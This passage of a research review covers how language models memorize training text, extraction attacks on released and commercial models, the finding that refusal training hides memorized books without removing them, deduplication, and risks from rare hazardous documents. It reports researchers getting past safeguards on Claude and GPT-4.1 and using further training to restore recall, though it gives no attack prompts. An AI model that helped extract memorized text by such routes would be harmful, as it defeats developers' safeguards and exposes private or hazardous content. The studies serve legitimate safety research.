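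Feldman's argument is much weaker for verbatim text. A label takes only a few bits to store, while a ten-page document takes thousands, and a model could learn the useful point of a document without its wording. Feldman also describes what the most accurate learner would do, and a language model that sees a document once may fall far short of that. His argument gives developers a reason not to expect training to discard every rare document as noise, but they cannot use it to predict how much of any one document a model will keep.

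In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks closer to language, including next-symbol prediction. In these tasks, any nearly optimal model must encode almost everything about a large share of its examples, including irrelevant details, because it cannot tell from a single example which details matter. The proof does not show that anyone could extract the stored examples efficiently. It also treats subgroups in the data as independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language.

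Limited capacity is another reason for caution in applying the theorem to large language models. In the theorem's tasks, a model must store a fixed share of the information in its training data, however large the dataset. A 70-billion-parameter model has room for less than 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Such models probably don't meet the theorem's conditions, either because they fall short of the best possible accuracy or because real documents have much more in common than the independent subgroups in the proof.

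## What has been extracted from released and commercial models

Limits on capacity and learning speed show what a model could memorize, but not what someone can extract from a particular model. Since 2020, researchers have tried to extract training text from models that companies had released, often without knowing what was in the training data. The amount they recover has grown from a few hundred short passages to whole books. Several models had seemed to have memorized almost no training text until researchers tested them differently.

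### GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web page text. The researchers generated many outputs and selected 1,800 that looked memorized, mostly because GPT-2 gave them an unusually high probability compared with a smaller model or a file-compression program. OpenAI checked these against the training data and confirmed that 604 were memorized. They included 109 pieces of news, 79 log files and error reports, 54 licences or legal notices, and 32 sets of contact details.

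Some of the 604 passages came from a single web page, but the repetition counts suggest that the model memorized them after many exposures rather than one. The study lists nine random-looking strings that each occurred on only one page, where they were repeated between 10 and 311 times. OpenAI also trained the model on the whole corpus about 12 times, so the model saw even the least repeated string about 120 times.

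Another page listed some Reddit links far more often than others, which created a natural experiment. The largest GPT-2 could produce every link that occurred at least 33 times, but none of the three reported links that occurred 17 times or fewer. Over 12 passes, 33 occurrences come to about 400 exposures. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, produced none of the links. Both results agree with the insertion experiments.

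Carlini and colleagues extracted the 604 passages using only simple prompts, and they concluded that GPT-2 had memorized far more. A more descriptive prompt could extract more of the same text. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 gave the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159" and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159".

### ChatGPT

The GPT-2 attack recovered about 0.00001% of the training data, whereas tests that prompted models with training passages found that they had memorized around 1%. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) considered two explanations for this gap. Attackers without the training data might be unable to find good prompts, or their attacks might already be producing plenty of training text that nobody could verify.

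Nasr et al. (2023) repeated an earlier extraction attack on nine open models with public training data. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and searched the training corpus for matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the generated tokens were part of such a match. Each model yielded between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings, so the main obstacle in the earlier attack had been verifying that outputs came from the training data. Longer runs recovered more strings, and a run 500 times longer on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model recovered more than 30 million.

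Under the same attack, ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, appeared to leak about 50 times less training text than any earlier model. Nasr and colleagues suspected the cause was alignment, the additional training that makes a model behave as a helpful assistant and decline some requests. They found another way of prompting ChatGPT that made it output training text 150 times more often. OpenAI's training data is private, so they checked the outputs against nine terabytes of public web text. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200 in fees and estimated that a larger budget would yield at least ten times as many.

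The attack failed on every other commercial model the researchers tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it. The more lasting result is that a test had found almost no memorized text in a model that contained a great deal of it.

### Books in open-weight models

Averages over a whole corpus can hide very uneven memorization. To measure it book by book, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 200 books on 14 models. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. They counted a character as extractable if it fell within any 50-token suffix that the model would produce at least once in a thousand attempts. This standard is much stricter than the thresholds calibrated on newer books, so the share of each book counted as extractable is lower.

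Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, the collection from which the researchers took the 200 books they tested. But the extractable share was about 96.3% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49.1% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, 12.5% for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and less than 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*. Most of the 200 books were below 2%, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen half of them, including many popular titles.

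Meta's newer models memorized more than its older ones of similar size. When the researchers counted only suffixes with a generation probability of at least 1%, they could extract 25.5% of *Harry Potter* from Llama 1 65B and 90.9% from Llama 3.1 70B. Google has reported the opposite trend for its own models. Meta's training corpora grew with each generation, so if dilution were the only factor, memorization should have declined. The newer corpora may have contained more copies of popular books, but Meta has not published those corpora.

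Models from different developers also reproduced widely different amounts of the same book. Two models about the size of Llama 3.1 70B, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, could reproduce only 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*.

Extracting a passage from a book also does not prove that the developer trained on that book. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, yet the model could reproduce four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two passages from *Beloved*, both containing lines that people often quote online.

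### Books in commercial systems

Companies that sell access to a model can add safeguards that an open-weight model lacks, such as filters that block copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. They used 13 books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily. To exclude chance matches, they counted only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words.

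Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 continued *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* on request. The researchers recovered 76.8% of the book from Gemini for $2.44 and 70.3% from Grok for $8.16. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers overcame their safeguards. Claude then reproduced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% and refused again at the end of the first chapter. The longest near-exact passage was 9,070 words, from Gemini. The longest string that Nasr and colleagues had extracted from ChatGPT was just over 4,000 characters.

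Apart from those on *Harry Potter*, most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, although Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. No system got past the opening of Courtney Milan's romance *The Duchess War*, or of the control, a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four systems ends. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced is about 3,700 words.

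These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the systems, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings for each one separately. The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 mostly reflects the point at which it refused, and a more intensive test recovered more text. The researchers call their results a loose lower bound on what the models had memorized.

### Training text in ordinary outputs

All these researchers were trying to extract training text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often models reproduce it when nobody is trying. They used three models with public training data:

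- Comma, with 7 billion parameters
- DFM Decoder, a version of Comma that its developers trained further, mostly on Danish
- OLMo 3 32B

For each kind of prompt, they generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens and searched the entire training corpus for matches. They tested DFM Decoder twice, once for each of its two corpora.

| Prompt | Outputs with at least 50 tokens of training text |
|---|---|
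| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Models rarely copied long passages when prompted with everyday sentences, but often did when generating text without a prompt. OLMo 3's rate without a prompt was 41.4%, and most of the matches that the researchers inspected were coding exercises or code. Among its outputs in ordinary language, the rate was 8.7%, still slightly above the 6.3% for prompts taken from training documents.

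Some of the reproduced text appeared only once in the training corpus, unlike boilerplate with thousands of copies. Depending on the prompt, such text made up 31% to 57% of the long spans that Comma and DFM Decoder reproduced. For OLMo 3, the share was 1% to 17%. This seems to contradict the evidence that models seldom memorize text that has only a few copies.

The contradiction is much weaker than it looks, because a long span, such as a standard licence followed by one project's name, can be unique as a whole even if most of it is common. When Barmina and colleagues counted only how often the first 50 tokens of each span occurred, the share of unique spans fell to between 14% and 24% for Comma and DFM Decoder, and to 6% or less for OLMo 3. They also searched only for exact copies, so some of the remaining spans may have near-duplicates.

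Text that occurs once in a corpus may also have had several exposures. Comma's developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens from a corpus of about 464 billion, which gives

2,000 / 464 ≈ 4.3

passes on average. DFM Decoder's further training included about 20 billion tokens of Danish from a corpus of 6.8 billion, or roughly three passes. The study therefore does not show that a model can memorize a passage from one exposure, but it does suggest that a passage with a single exact copy is not always safe from reproduction.

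Everyday prompts rarely produced a long span that occurred only once in the corpus. Such a span appeared in about 80 of the 40,000 outputs by the looser count and about 40, or one in a thousand, by the stricter count.

The rates may differ for chatbots, since all three models were base models, which have not been trained to be assistants. The everyday sentences were also not real user requests. Barmina and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 15% of the text from chat models overlapped with the web, but that study counted matches of only 50 characters, which is short enough to include many stock phrases.

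### What refusal training changes

There is now direct evidence that a model can hold enough information to reproduce a text, even if it never does so in normal use. In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". This is true in the limited sense that a model does not keep its training texts as files.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that further training could restore verbatim recall in three leading models. After it, the models reproduced long passages, including unbroken stretches of more than 460 words, from books by authors whose work was not in the new training data.

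Llama 3.1 405B allowed the most direct comparison between the text a model has stored and the text it outputs, because Meta released it both as a base model and as a chat assistant. The score was the share of a book's words that appeared in matching runs of at least five words, with matches combined across 100 outputs for each excerpt.

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Share of a book recovered |
|---|---|
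| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| Chat assistant | 10.5–24.5% |
| Chat assistant after further training | 49.7–80.3% |

Liu and colleagues set a low minimum of five consecutive words for counting text as recovered. In their tests on unrelated authors, more than three-quarters of the recovered words came from runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% came from runs of 50 or more. The percentages therefore exaggerate how much continuous text the models reproduced, and the longest runs are better evidence of it. Before further training, OpenAI's GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 test books.

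Training a model to refuse can therefore change what it outputs without removing what it has memorized. An assistant that declines to recite a book may reproduce long passages of it verbatim when someone changes the prompt or trains the model further. Because those passages appear in neither the prompt nor the new training data, and are far too long to arise by chance, the model's parameters must already have encoded them while the assistant was refusing.

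The tests on commercial systems are particularly strong evidence that a model can refuse to reproduce text it still retains, because the researchers could not alter the models. The same parameters produced both Claude's refusals and nearly all of *Harry Potter*. The Llama results leave open whether refusal training removes any memorized text. Recall did not fully return to the base model's level, either because the chat training had erased some of the text or because the further training did not restore all of it.

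A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model does not contain a text. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can train further. (Unlearning, which aims to remove the knowledge itself, is a separate question.)

Courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper describe a German ruling of November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, and a British ruling that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained no copies of the photographs at issue. They expect US courts to ask how easily someone can extract the work. That test may be sensible for copyright, but it is too lenient for a weapons protocol, because a determined user needs to extract the protocol only once.

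### Famous books and rare documents

The argument about refusals applies only to text a model has memorized, and nearly all the striking examples are famous books. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between how many readers had rated a book on Goodreads and how much of it the models reproduced. Eighty of their 81 books were in at least one of two large pirated collections, and many passages were also on the open web.

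To check this, they searched two web corpora, totaling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the longest passages they had recovered. An exact search missed about 90% of those longer than 150 words, but only about 13% were still missing when the search ignored capitalization and punctuation. So most of these long passages had at least one slightly altered copy on the web.

A hazardous paper with two or three copies is more like *Sandman Slim* than *Harry Potter*, and an obscure technical paper probably has fewer copies online than any commercially published novel. The book studies therefore give little reason to expect a model to memorize such a paper word for word. But they also show that if a model has memorized it, training the model to refuse may hide the text without removing it.

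Extraction studies also detect only the copying they test for. Ahmed and colleagues compared each output with one chosen book, and Nasr and colleagues could recognize only text that was in their nine terabytes of web pages. Barmina and colleagues could search the whole training corpus. When they prompted the models with the opening of a training document, 9.0% to 13.6% of the outputs contained a long match with something in the corpus, but only 1.0% to 2.2% reproduced the document's next 50 tokens. The standard extraction test checks only for that continuation, so it would have missed most of the copying.

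Someone trying to extract a dangerous document has a harder version of the same problem, because they have no original to compare the output with. The study of open-weight models points out that a person who prompts a model a thousand times for a passage has no way to tell which response is the real one. GPT-4.1 wrote fluent scenes for *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and much the same events, but the researchers found no extended stretch of the actual text. A reader with the novel can see the difference at once, but someone without the original protocol would need another way to check whether the model had recalled a temperature or made it up.

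## What removing duplicates does

The books that models reproduce at length tend to have many copies online. Deduplication, which deletes the extra copies from the corpus before training, greatly reduces how much repeated text a model reproduces. It works less well on text that circulates in slightly different versions, and it does not remove documents that appear only once.

### Finding repeated text

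C4, the corpus of cleaned web pages, has 360 million documents, which form about 65 quadrillion pairs, too many to compare one by one. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) adapted two older algorithms that avoid comparing every pair, and many later corpora were deduplicated with one or both.

The first algorithm finds stretches of at least 50 tokens that occur word for word in more than one document. It joins the whole corpus into one long string and sorts every position in that string alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" start with the same three letters, so "ana" occurs twice in "banana". This sorted list is called a suffix array, and the algorithm can find every repeated passage by comparing neighbours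 in one pass. It then deletes the repeated stretch from one of the documents and keeps the rest of that document.

The second algorithm, MinHash, looks for whole documents that are nearly the same. It breaks each document into all its runs of five consecutive tokens and estimates the similarity s of two documents, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. To do this quickly, it gives each document a signature of 9,000 numbers, and any one of these matches between two documents with probability s. Lee and colleagues divided the signature into 450 groups of 20 and flagged a pair of documents if at least one group matched completely. The probability of that is

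1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

which is 99.5% when s is 0.8, 30% when it is 0.7 and under 2% when it is 0.6. A slower check then confirmed that the flagged documents really were close, and the program removed the surplus ones entirely.

Each method misses duplicated text that the other can find. MinHash misses a long quotation shared by two otherwise different articles, while exact matching misses copies that differ often enough. If a copy of a 500-token document has every 50th token changed, the two share no run of 50 tokens, so exact matching finds nothing, but MinHash flags the pair almost every time. If every 25th token is changed, the documents are still 96% identical, but s falls to 0.66 because each change alters five of the five-token runs that MinHash compares. MinHash would then flag the pair only about 12% of the time.

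In C4, Lee and colleagues found that 7.2% of tokens belonged to exact repeats and 3.0% of documents were near-duplicates. Nearly a quarter of the documents that MinHash removed contained no exact 50-token match. Many near-duplicates were machine-generated pages, such as flight adverts that differed only in the cities and dates. C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations still occurred 61,036 times.

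### How much less a model copies

Lee and colleagues then trained one model on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version, the same three models that Carlini and colleagues later tested. Each model generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. The table gives the share of generated tokens that were part of a 50-token exact copy of training text.

| Version of C4 | After one pass over the data | After two passes |
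|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 6 to 14 without reducing the models' general ability. Models trained on the smaller, deduplicated dataset predicted new text as well as the original model did, and sometimes better.

These rates are averages over everything a model outputs, and the most repeated passages dominate them. Lee and colleagues noticed that much of the copied text was innocuous. The tenfold drop therefore does not mean a protocol with two copies in the corpus became ten times harder to extract.

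Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often 100-character strings from the training data appeared in the unprompted output of models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. A string with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. A model that drew passages at random from its training data would have output it only ten times as often.

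The rise is this steep partly because an extra copy makes every token in the passage more probable, and the probability of generating the whole passage is the product of the token probabilities. In the experiment that repeated OLMo 2's final training stage, log probability grew in proportion to the number of copies, which implies that generation probability grows exponentially. But Kandpal and colleagues counted naturally occurring duplicates, and text with many copies is often boilerplate that is easy to predict, so the factor of 1,000 is probably too high for an ordinary passage.

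They also tested two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. In a million samples, the model trained on the original C4 produced 1.43 million different 400-character strings from its training data. The model trained on C4 with exact repeats removed produced 68,000, or 21 times fewer. Attackers also need to recognize which outputs are training text, and the best of three tests for this worked almost as well on the deduplicated model as on the original.

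### Damage to the model from repeated text

Besides increasing leakage, duplicates can make a model perform worse. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models at Anthropic on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 90% of the tokens appeared once and the other 10% came from a small subset that the model saw repeatedly. When an 800-million-parameter model saw 0.1% of the data 100 times, it performed about as well as a model half its size.

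The damage was greatest at intermediate levels of repetition. Repeating a larger subset a few times did little harm, and so did repeating a tiny subset thousands of times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the worst case is a subset small enough to memorize but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity.

The capacity estimates allow a rough check of this idea. The worst-case subset has 100 million tokens, or about 300 million bits at 3 bits per token. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, an 800-million-parameter model can store 1.6 to 2.9 billion bits. Memorizing the subset would use 10 to 19% of that capacity, which is substantial but well short of half. Lost storage space therefore probably does not explain all of the damage.

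Some of the damage from repeated training data seems to come from harm to general skills such as copying. In one study, when 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful repetition rate, the effect on overall performance was like losing at most 15% of the parameters. But on a copying test, which measured how well models predicted a paragraph that appeared 11 times in a row, some models performed like models a third of their size. Induction heads, the attention components that continue a pattern by looking up where it occurred earlier in the prompt, were also disproportionately damaged.

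Deduplication spread quickly. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that most developers of large models by that time made only one pass over their training data, and that most who described their data preparation in detail used some form of deduplication.

### Copies that differ by a few words

Removing only exact duplicates is not enough, because a model also learns a passage from inexact copies of it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) showed this in *Mosaic Memory*. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books into which they had inserted artificial 100-token sequences, then measured how reliably a test could tell those sequences from others the model had never seen. Guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.59 when a sequence appeared once and 0.90 when it appeared ten times. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens replaced, the score was still 0.87, and with 32 tokens replaced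 it was 0.68.

In a larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one. They found how many exact copies would give the same test score as a set of altered copies, then divided that number by the number of altered copies. The ranges for replaced tokens cover four models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the range for paraphrases covers three paraphrasing models. The other figures are for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

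| Change to a 100-token passage | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| Passage shuffled so that a tenth of token pairs change order | 0.53 |
| Passage cut into 20-token pieces, scattered through the data | 0.48 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

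Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore raise the memorization score more than one exact copy does. The score measures whether a test can detect that the passage was in the training data, which is easier than making the model recite it. However, Shilov and colleagues also tested approximate extraction, and altered copies contributed to it to a similar degree.

Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives instead of random ones raised a copy's value only from 0.54 to 0.65. Paraphrases kept the meaning of the whole passage but had less value than copies with 15 tokens replaced at random, and the paraphrases with the most value reused the most wording.

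Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, suggest that texts with the same meaning act more like duplicates in more capable models. For each of 1,000 documents, they measured the gradient, the direction in which training on that document would push the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients for a document and its translation into Chinese, French or German were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English documents. In stronger models, the two gradients were much more alike, so training on the translation should have some of the effect of training on the original again.

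The two findings are compatible, because a translation can reinforce the facts in a document without making the model more likely to reproduce its exact wording. Kazdan and colleagues did not test recitation, and Shilov and colleagues used small models that they trained further rather than from scratch. Paraphrases may contribute more to verbatim memorization in a large model, but there is no direct evidence of this yet.

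Altered copies also make the earlier studies of repetition harder to interpret. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in the Pile had at least one other copy with no more than four tokens replaced. For 10% of them, there were as many of these altered copies as exact ones. A study that counted only exact copies would have attributed the effect of the altered copies to the exact ones, and so overestimated how much a model memorizes from a given number of copies.

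### What survives deduplication

SlimPajama is a public corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its creators compared whole documents and removed near-duplicates, which eliminated 49.6% of the original data. Shilov and colleagues still found more than 700,000 sequences that occurred at least 1,000 times, because removing near-identical documents does not remove passages repeated across otherwise different documents.

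They took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched a twentieth of the corpus for altered versions. Scaled up to the full corpus, each sequence had about 4,000 altered copies within 14 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing exact 50-token matches would eliminate many of the closest ones but leave about 6,000 within 30 edits. If each of those is worth 0.3 of an exact copy, together they are worth

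6,000 × 0.3 = 1,800

exact copies, more than the 1,000 that deduplication would have removed. This assumes that the contributions simply add up, which may not hold for thousands of copies. These sequences are also unusual, since the researchers chose them for their many repeats. One group came from Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow a template, and a randomly chosen passage would have far fewer altered copies.

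Near-copies that survive deduplication would explain why models trained on deduplicated data still recite some text. Lee and colleagues found that such models were still more likely to copy the continuation of a prompt if the prompt came from a document that had duplicates in the original C4, and later tests by Carlini and colleagues are consistent with this. In *Train Once, Answer All*, a model completed 74.4% of the test passages although it had never seen them word for word in training.

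Near-duplicates may also weaken the Goldfish loss, which the developers of Apertus used to suppress recitation. Liu and colleagues point out that if the loss skips different tokens in each version of a text, a model could still piece together the full text, as their models did from altered copies. The Apertus results do not settle this because they concern repeated book excerpts, not altered ones.

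Documents that resemble each other only in meaning are even harder to remove, and they become more common as a corpus grows. Kazdan and colleagues converted about 190 million documents from a deduplicated educational corpus into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. The distance shrank at a steady, predictable rate up to about a million documents, and much faster beyond 10 million. In a corpus of machine-written text, the speed-up came at about a tenth of that size.

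### Repeating data on purpose

Recent open corpora still use much the same methods. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model, reports first removing exact duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which texts a program has already processed. This eliminated about 17% of the documents and left 40.2 billion. Near-duplicates were then removed across the entire collection, including 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compares four ways of removing duplicates, two with Bloom filters and two that combine exact matching with MinHash.

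The K2-V2 developers describe the most important benefit of deduplication as "controllable upsampling", meaning that they can choose which text to repeat instead of keeping however many copies appear on the web. Other developers repeat data because good text is scarce. Comma, for example, was trained on about four passes over its corpus.

Repeated passes over the training data restore some of the exposures that deduplication removed. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a second pass increased copying by 22% in one deduplicated model and by 40% in the other, but copying fell in the model trained on the original data. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes in a 117-million-parameter model roughly tripled how often training strings appeared in the model's output, regardless of how many times each string was duplicated.

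That is still less than the effect they found for duplicates. If a string with ten copies appears 1,000 times as often in the output as a string with one, doubling the copies should make a string appear about eight times as often. The gap may arise because text with many copies is also easier to predict, or because a second pass repeats the rest of the training data too, so the passage's relative frequency stays the same. But relative frequency cannot be all that matters, because a second pass still increased copying in three of these four models.

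How often a developer can usefully repeat data depends on the size of the model and the corpus. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes 146-million-parameter models trained on a corpus of 100 million tokens. They performed best after 59 passes, with or without further deduplication. By then, each passage had appeared in training at least 59 times, well above the 8 to 16 exposures at which exact reproduction first appeared in the insertion experiments.

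Repeating training data has greater drawbacks for larger models. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that repeated tokens still help a model but add an overfitting penalty that grows faster than the number of repeats. The penalty is steeper for larger models and for smaller stocks of unique text. Kazdan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models of 34 to 344 million parameters, where a limited supply of different documents barely affected the smallest models but increasingly held back the larger ones. This gives developers of large models a reason to limit the number of passes over the data, though they may still repeat a small, valued source such as scientific papers more often than the rest of the corpus.

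### What this means for a hazardous document

If 20 websites post the same dangerous protocol word for word and a developer trains for three passes over the data, deduplication cuts the model's exposures to the protocol from 60 to three. In the insertion experiments, models almost never reproduced text exactly after so few exposures. Deduplication therefore takes little effort and is a real safeguard against recitation of text that people repost unchanged.

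Deduplication helps much less if each site edits the text. If each site changes a tenth of the tokens at scattered points, both exact matching and MinHash would probably miss the copies. If each of the 19 altered versions counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, they and the original would together equal about 12 exact copies per pass. If 20 authors instead describe the procedure in their own words, deduplication will keep all 20 accounts, and the varied wording can help a model learn facts that it can use elsewhere.

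A protocol that occurs only once stays in the corpus, and its share of the data grows as duplicates of other documents disappear. SlimPajama's creators removed half of their data, which doubled the share of every document that had no duplicates. A developer who then trains on the same number of tokens as before, without adding new text, will make twice as many passes over each of those documents.

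Deleting repeated passages can also separate a text from its context. Lee and colleagues warn that attributions often recur across documents, so deduplication may remove them and keep the content. It could also remove a standard safety warning from the laboratory protocols that share it.

Deduplication also ignores what a text is about, so it will keep the only copy of a recipe for nerve gas. Lee and colleagues likewise say that deduplication is not sufficient to remove bank passwords and medical records, and that these should never be in the training data.

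## What the results imply for rare facts and hazardous knowledge

Deduplication does not remove a hazardous document that appears only once in the corpus, so the model will still train on it once or perhaps a few times. Whether the model retains anything from it depends partly on the type of content, because exact strings, facts and skills seem to need different amounts of exposure.

### Strings seen once or a few times

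Email addresses are a convenient test of whether models memorize rare text, because an address in a model's output either matches a real one or does not. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested seven models trained on the Pile: four Pythia models, two small GPT-Neo models and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which Carlini and colleagues grouped with GPT-Neo. Makhlouf and Marquez's team identified 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers in the Pile's Enron emails.

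Each model was prompted with blank email headers, general sentences such as "please send an email to", and the first twelve words of real training emails. Each combination of model and prompt type had three runs of 5,000 prompts, for 63 runs in all. An address counted as recovered if it appeared in the output of any run.

| Times in the training data | Addresses | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
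| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

Together, the models recovered about one in 600 of the addresses that occurred once and more than one in four of those that occurred at least 50 times. No single model recovered as many. GPT-J, which leaked the most addresses, produced about 400 real ones in a typical run with its most productive prompts.

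Even one in 600 may overstate how much the models memorized from a single occurrence. Some Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, so a model can produce a real one by combining a common first name with a common surname. The recovery rate hardly changes between one occurrence and five, as it would if the low-count recoveries were lucky guesses, whereas memorization should make it rise. (Three recoveries are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.5%.) The study has no comparison group of real addresses missing from the training data, so there is no way to estimate how many recoveries were guesses.

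Phone numbers follow the same pattern at higher rates. The models recovered 8 of the 564 numbers that occurred once and 26.3% of those that occurred 46 or more times. Phone numbers are harder to guess, but those in one office often share all but their last four digits. The models also made many guesses, and with the general sentences, GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 939 different phone numbers per run, of which 15 were real.

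However, this kind of test can miss text that a model has memorized. Each run used 5,000 prompts to test for some 114,000 addresses and numbers, and most of the prompts didn't target a particular one. The rates therefore describe what leaks to someone looking for any personal details they can find. But the insertion experiments, which prompted models with the text just before the target, also found almost no exact reproduction when the training data contained fewer than about eight copies of the target.

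Banaei and colleagues found that one exposure to a passage changed the probability of each token by about 2%. Repetition may be necessary partly to preserve that effect. According to *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, training the Pythia models on other text tended to weaken their memorization of the most heavily repeated passages. This suggests that the repeats helped to prevent forgetting, a protection that a passage occurring only once would lack.

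### Facts in the long tail

The risk of misuse depends more on which facts a model has learned than on which exact strings it can reproduce. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) found that models answered questions about a person, place or thing more accurately when more training documents mentioned it.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked at model size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. Software checked each reference against databases and another model judged its relevance, which gave a score between 0 and 1. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the score roughly followed

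score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

where P is the model's size in billions of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on rural dropout prevention. For one with 405 billion, it gives 0.81 and 0.35. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores, so much depends on other things. The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on the first topic and only 0.43 on the second.

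Larger models also recalled less famous papers. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. But a paper with 806 citations is hardly rare, since hundreds of other papers give its title. The models also chose which ten references to offer, so the scores mostly reflect the best-known work on each topic. And the number of works on a topic is only a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data, which the researchers could not see. The study is good evidence that larger models recall rarer facts, but it cannot show how many times a model must see a fact to recall it.

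Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled the number of exposures directly by training small models (around 40 million parameters) on invented biographies whose subjects came up between 1 and 256 times, in varied wording. In one version, they mixed the biographies into web text to make a billion-token corpus, and the models rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures.

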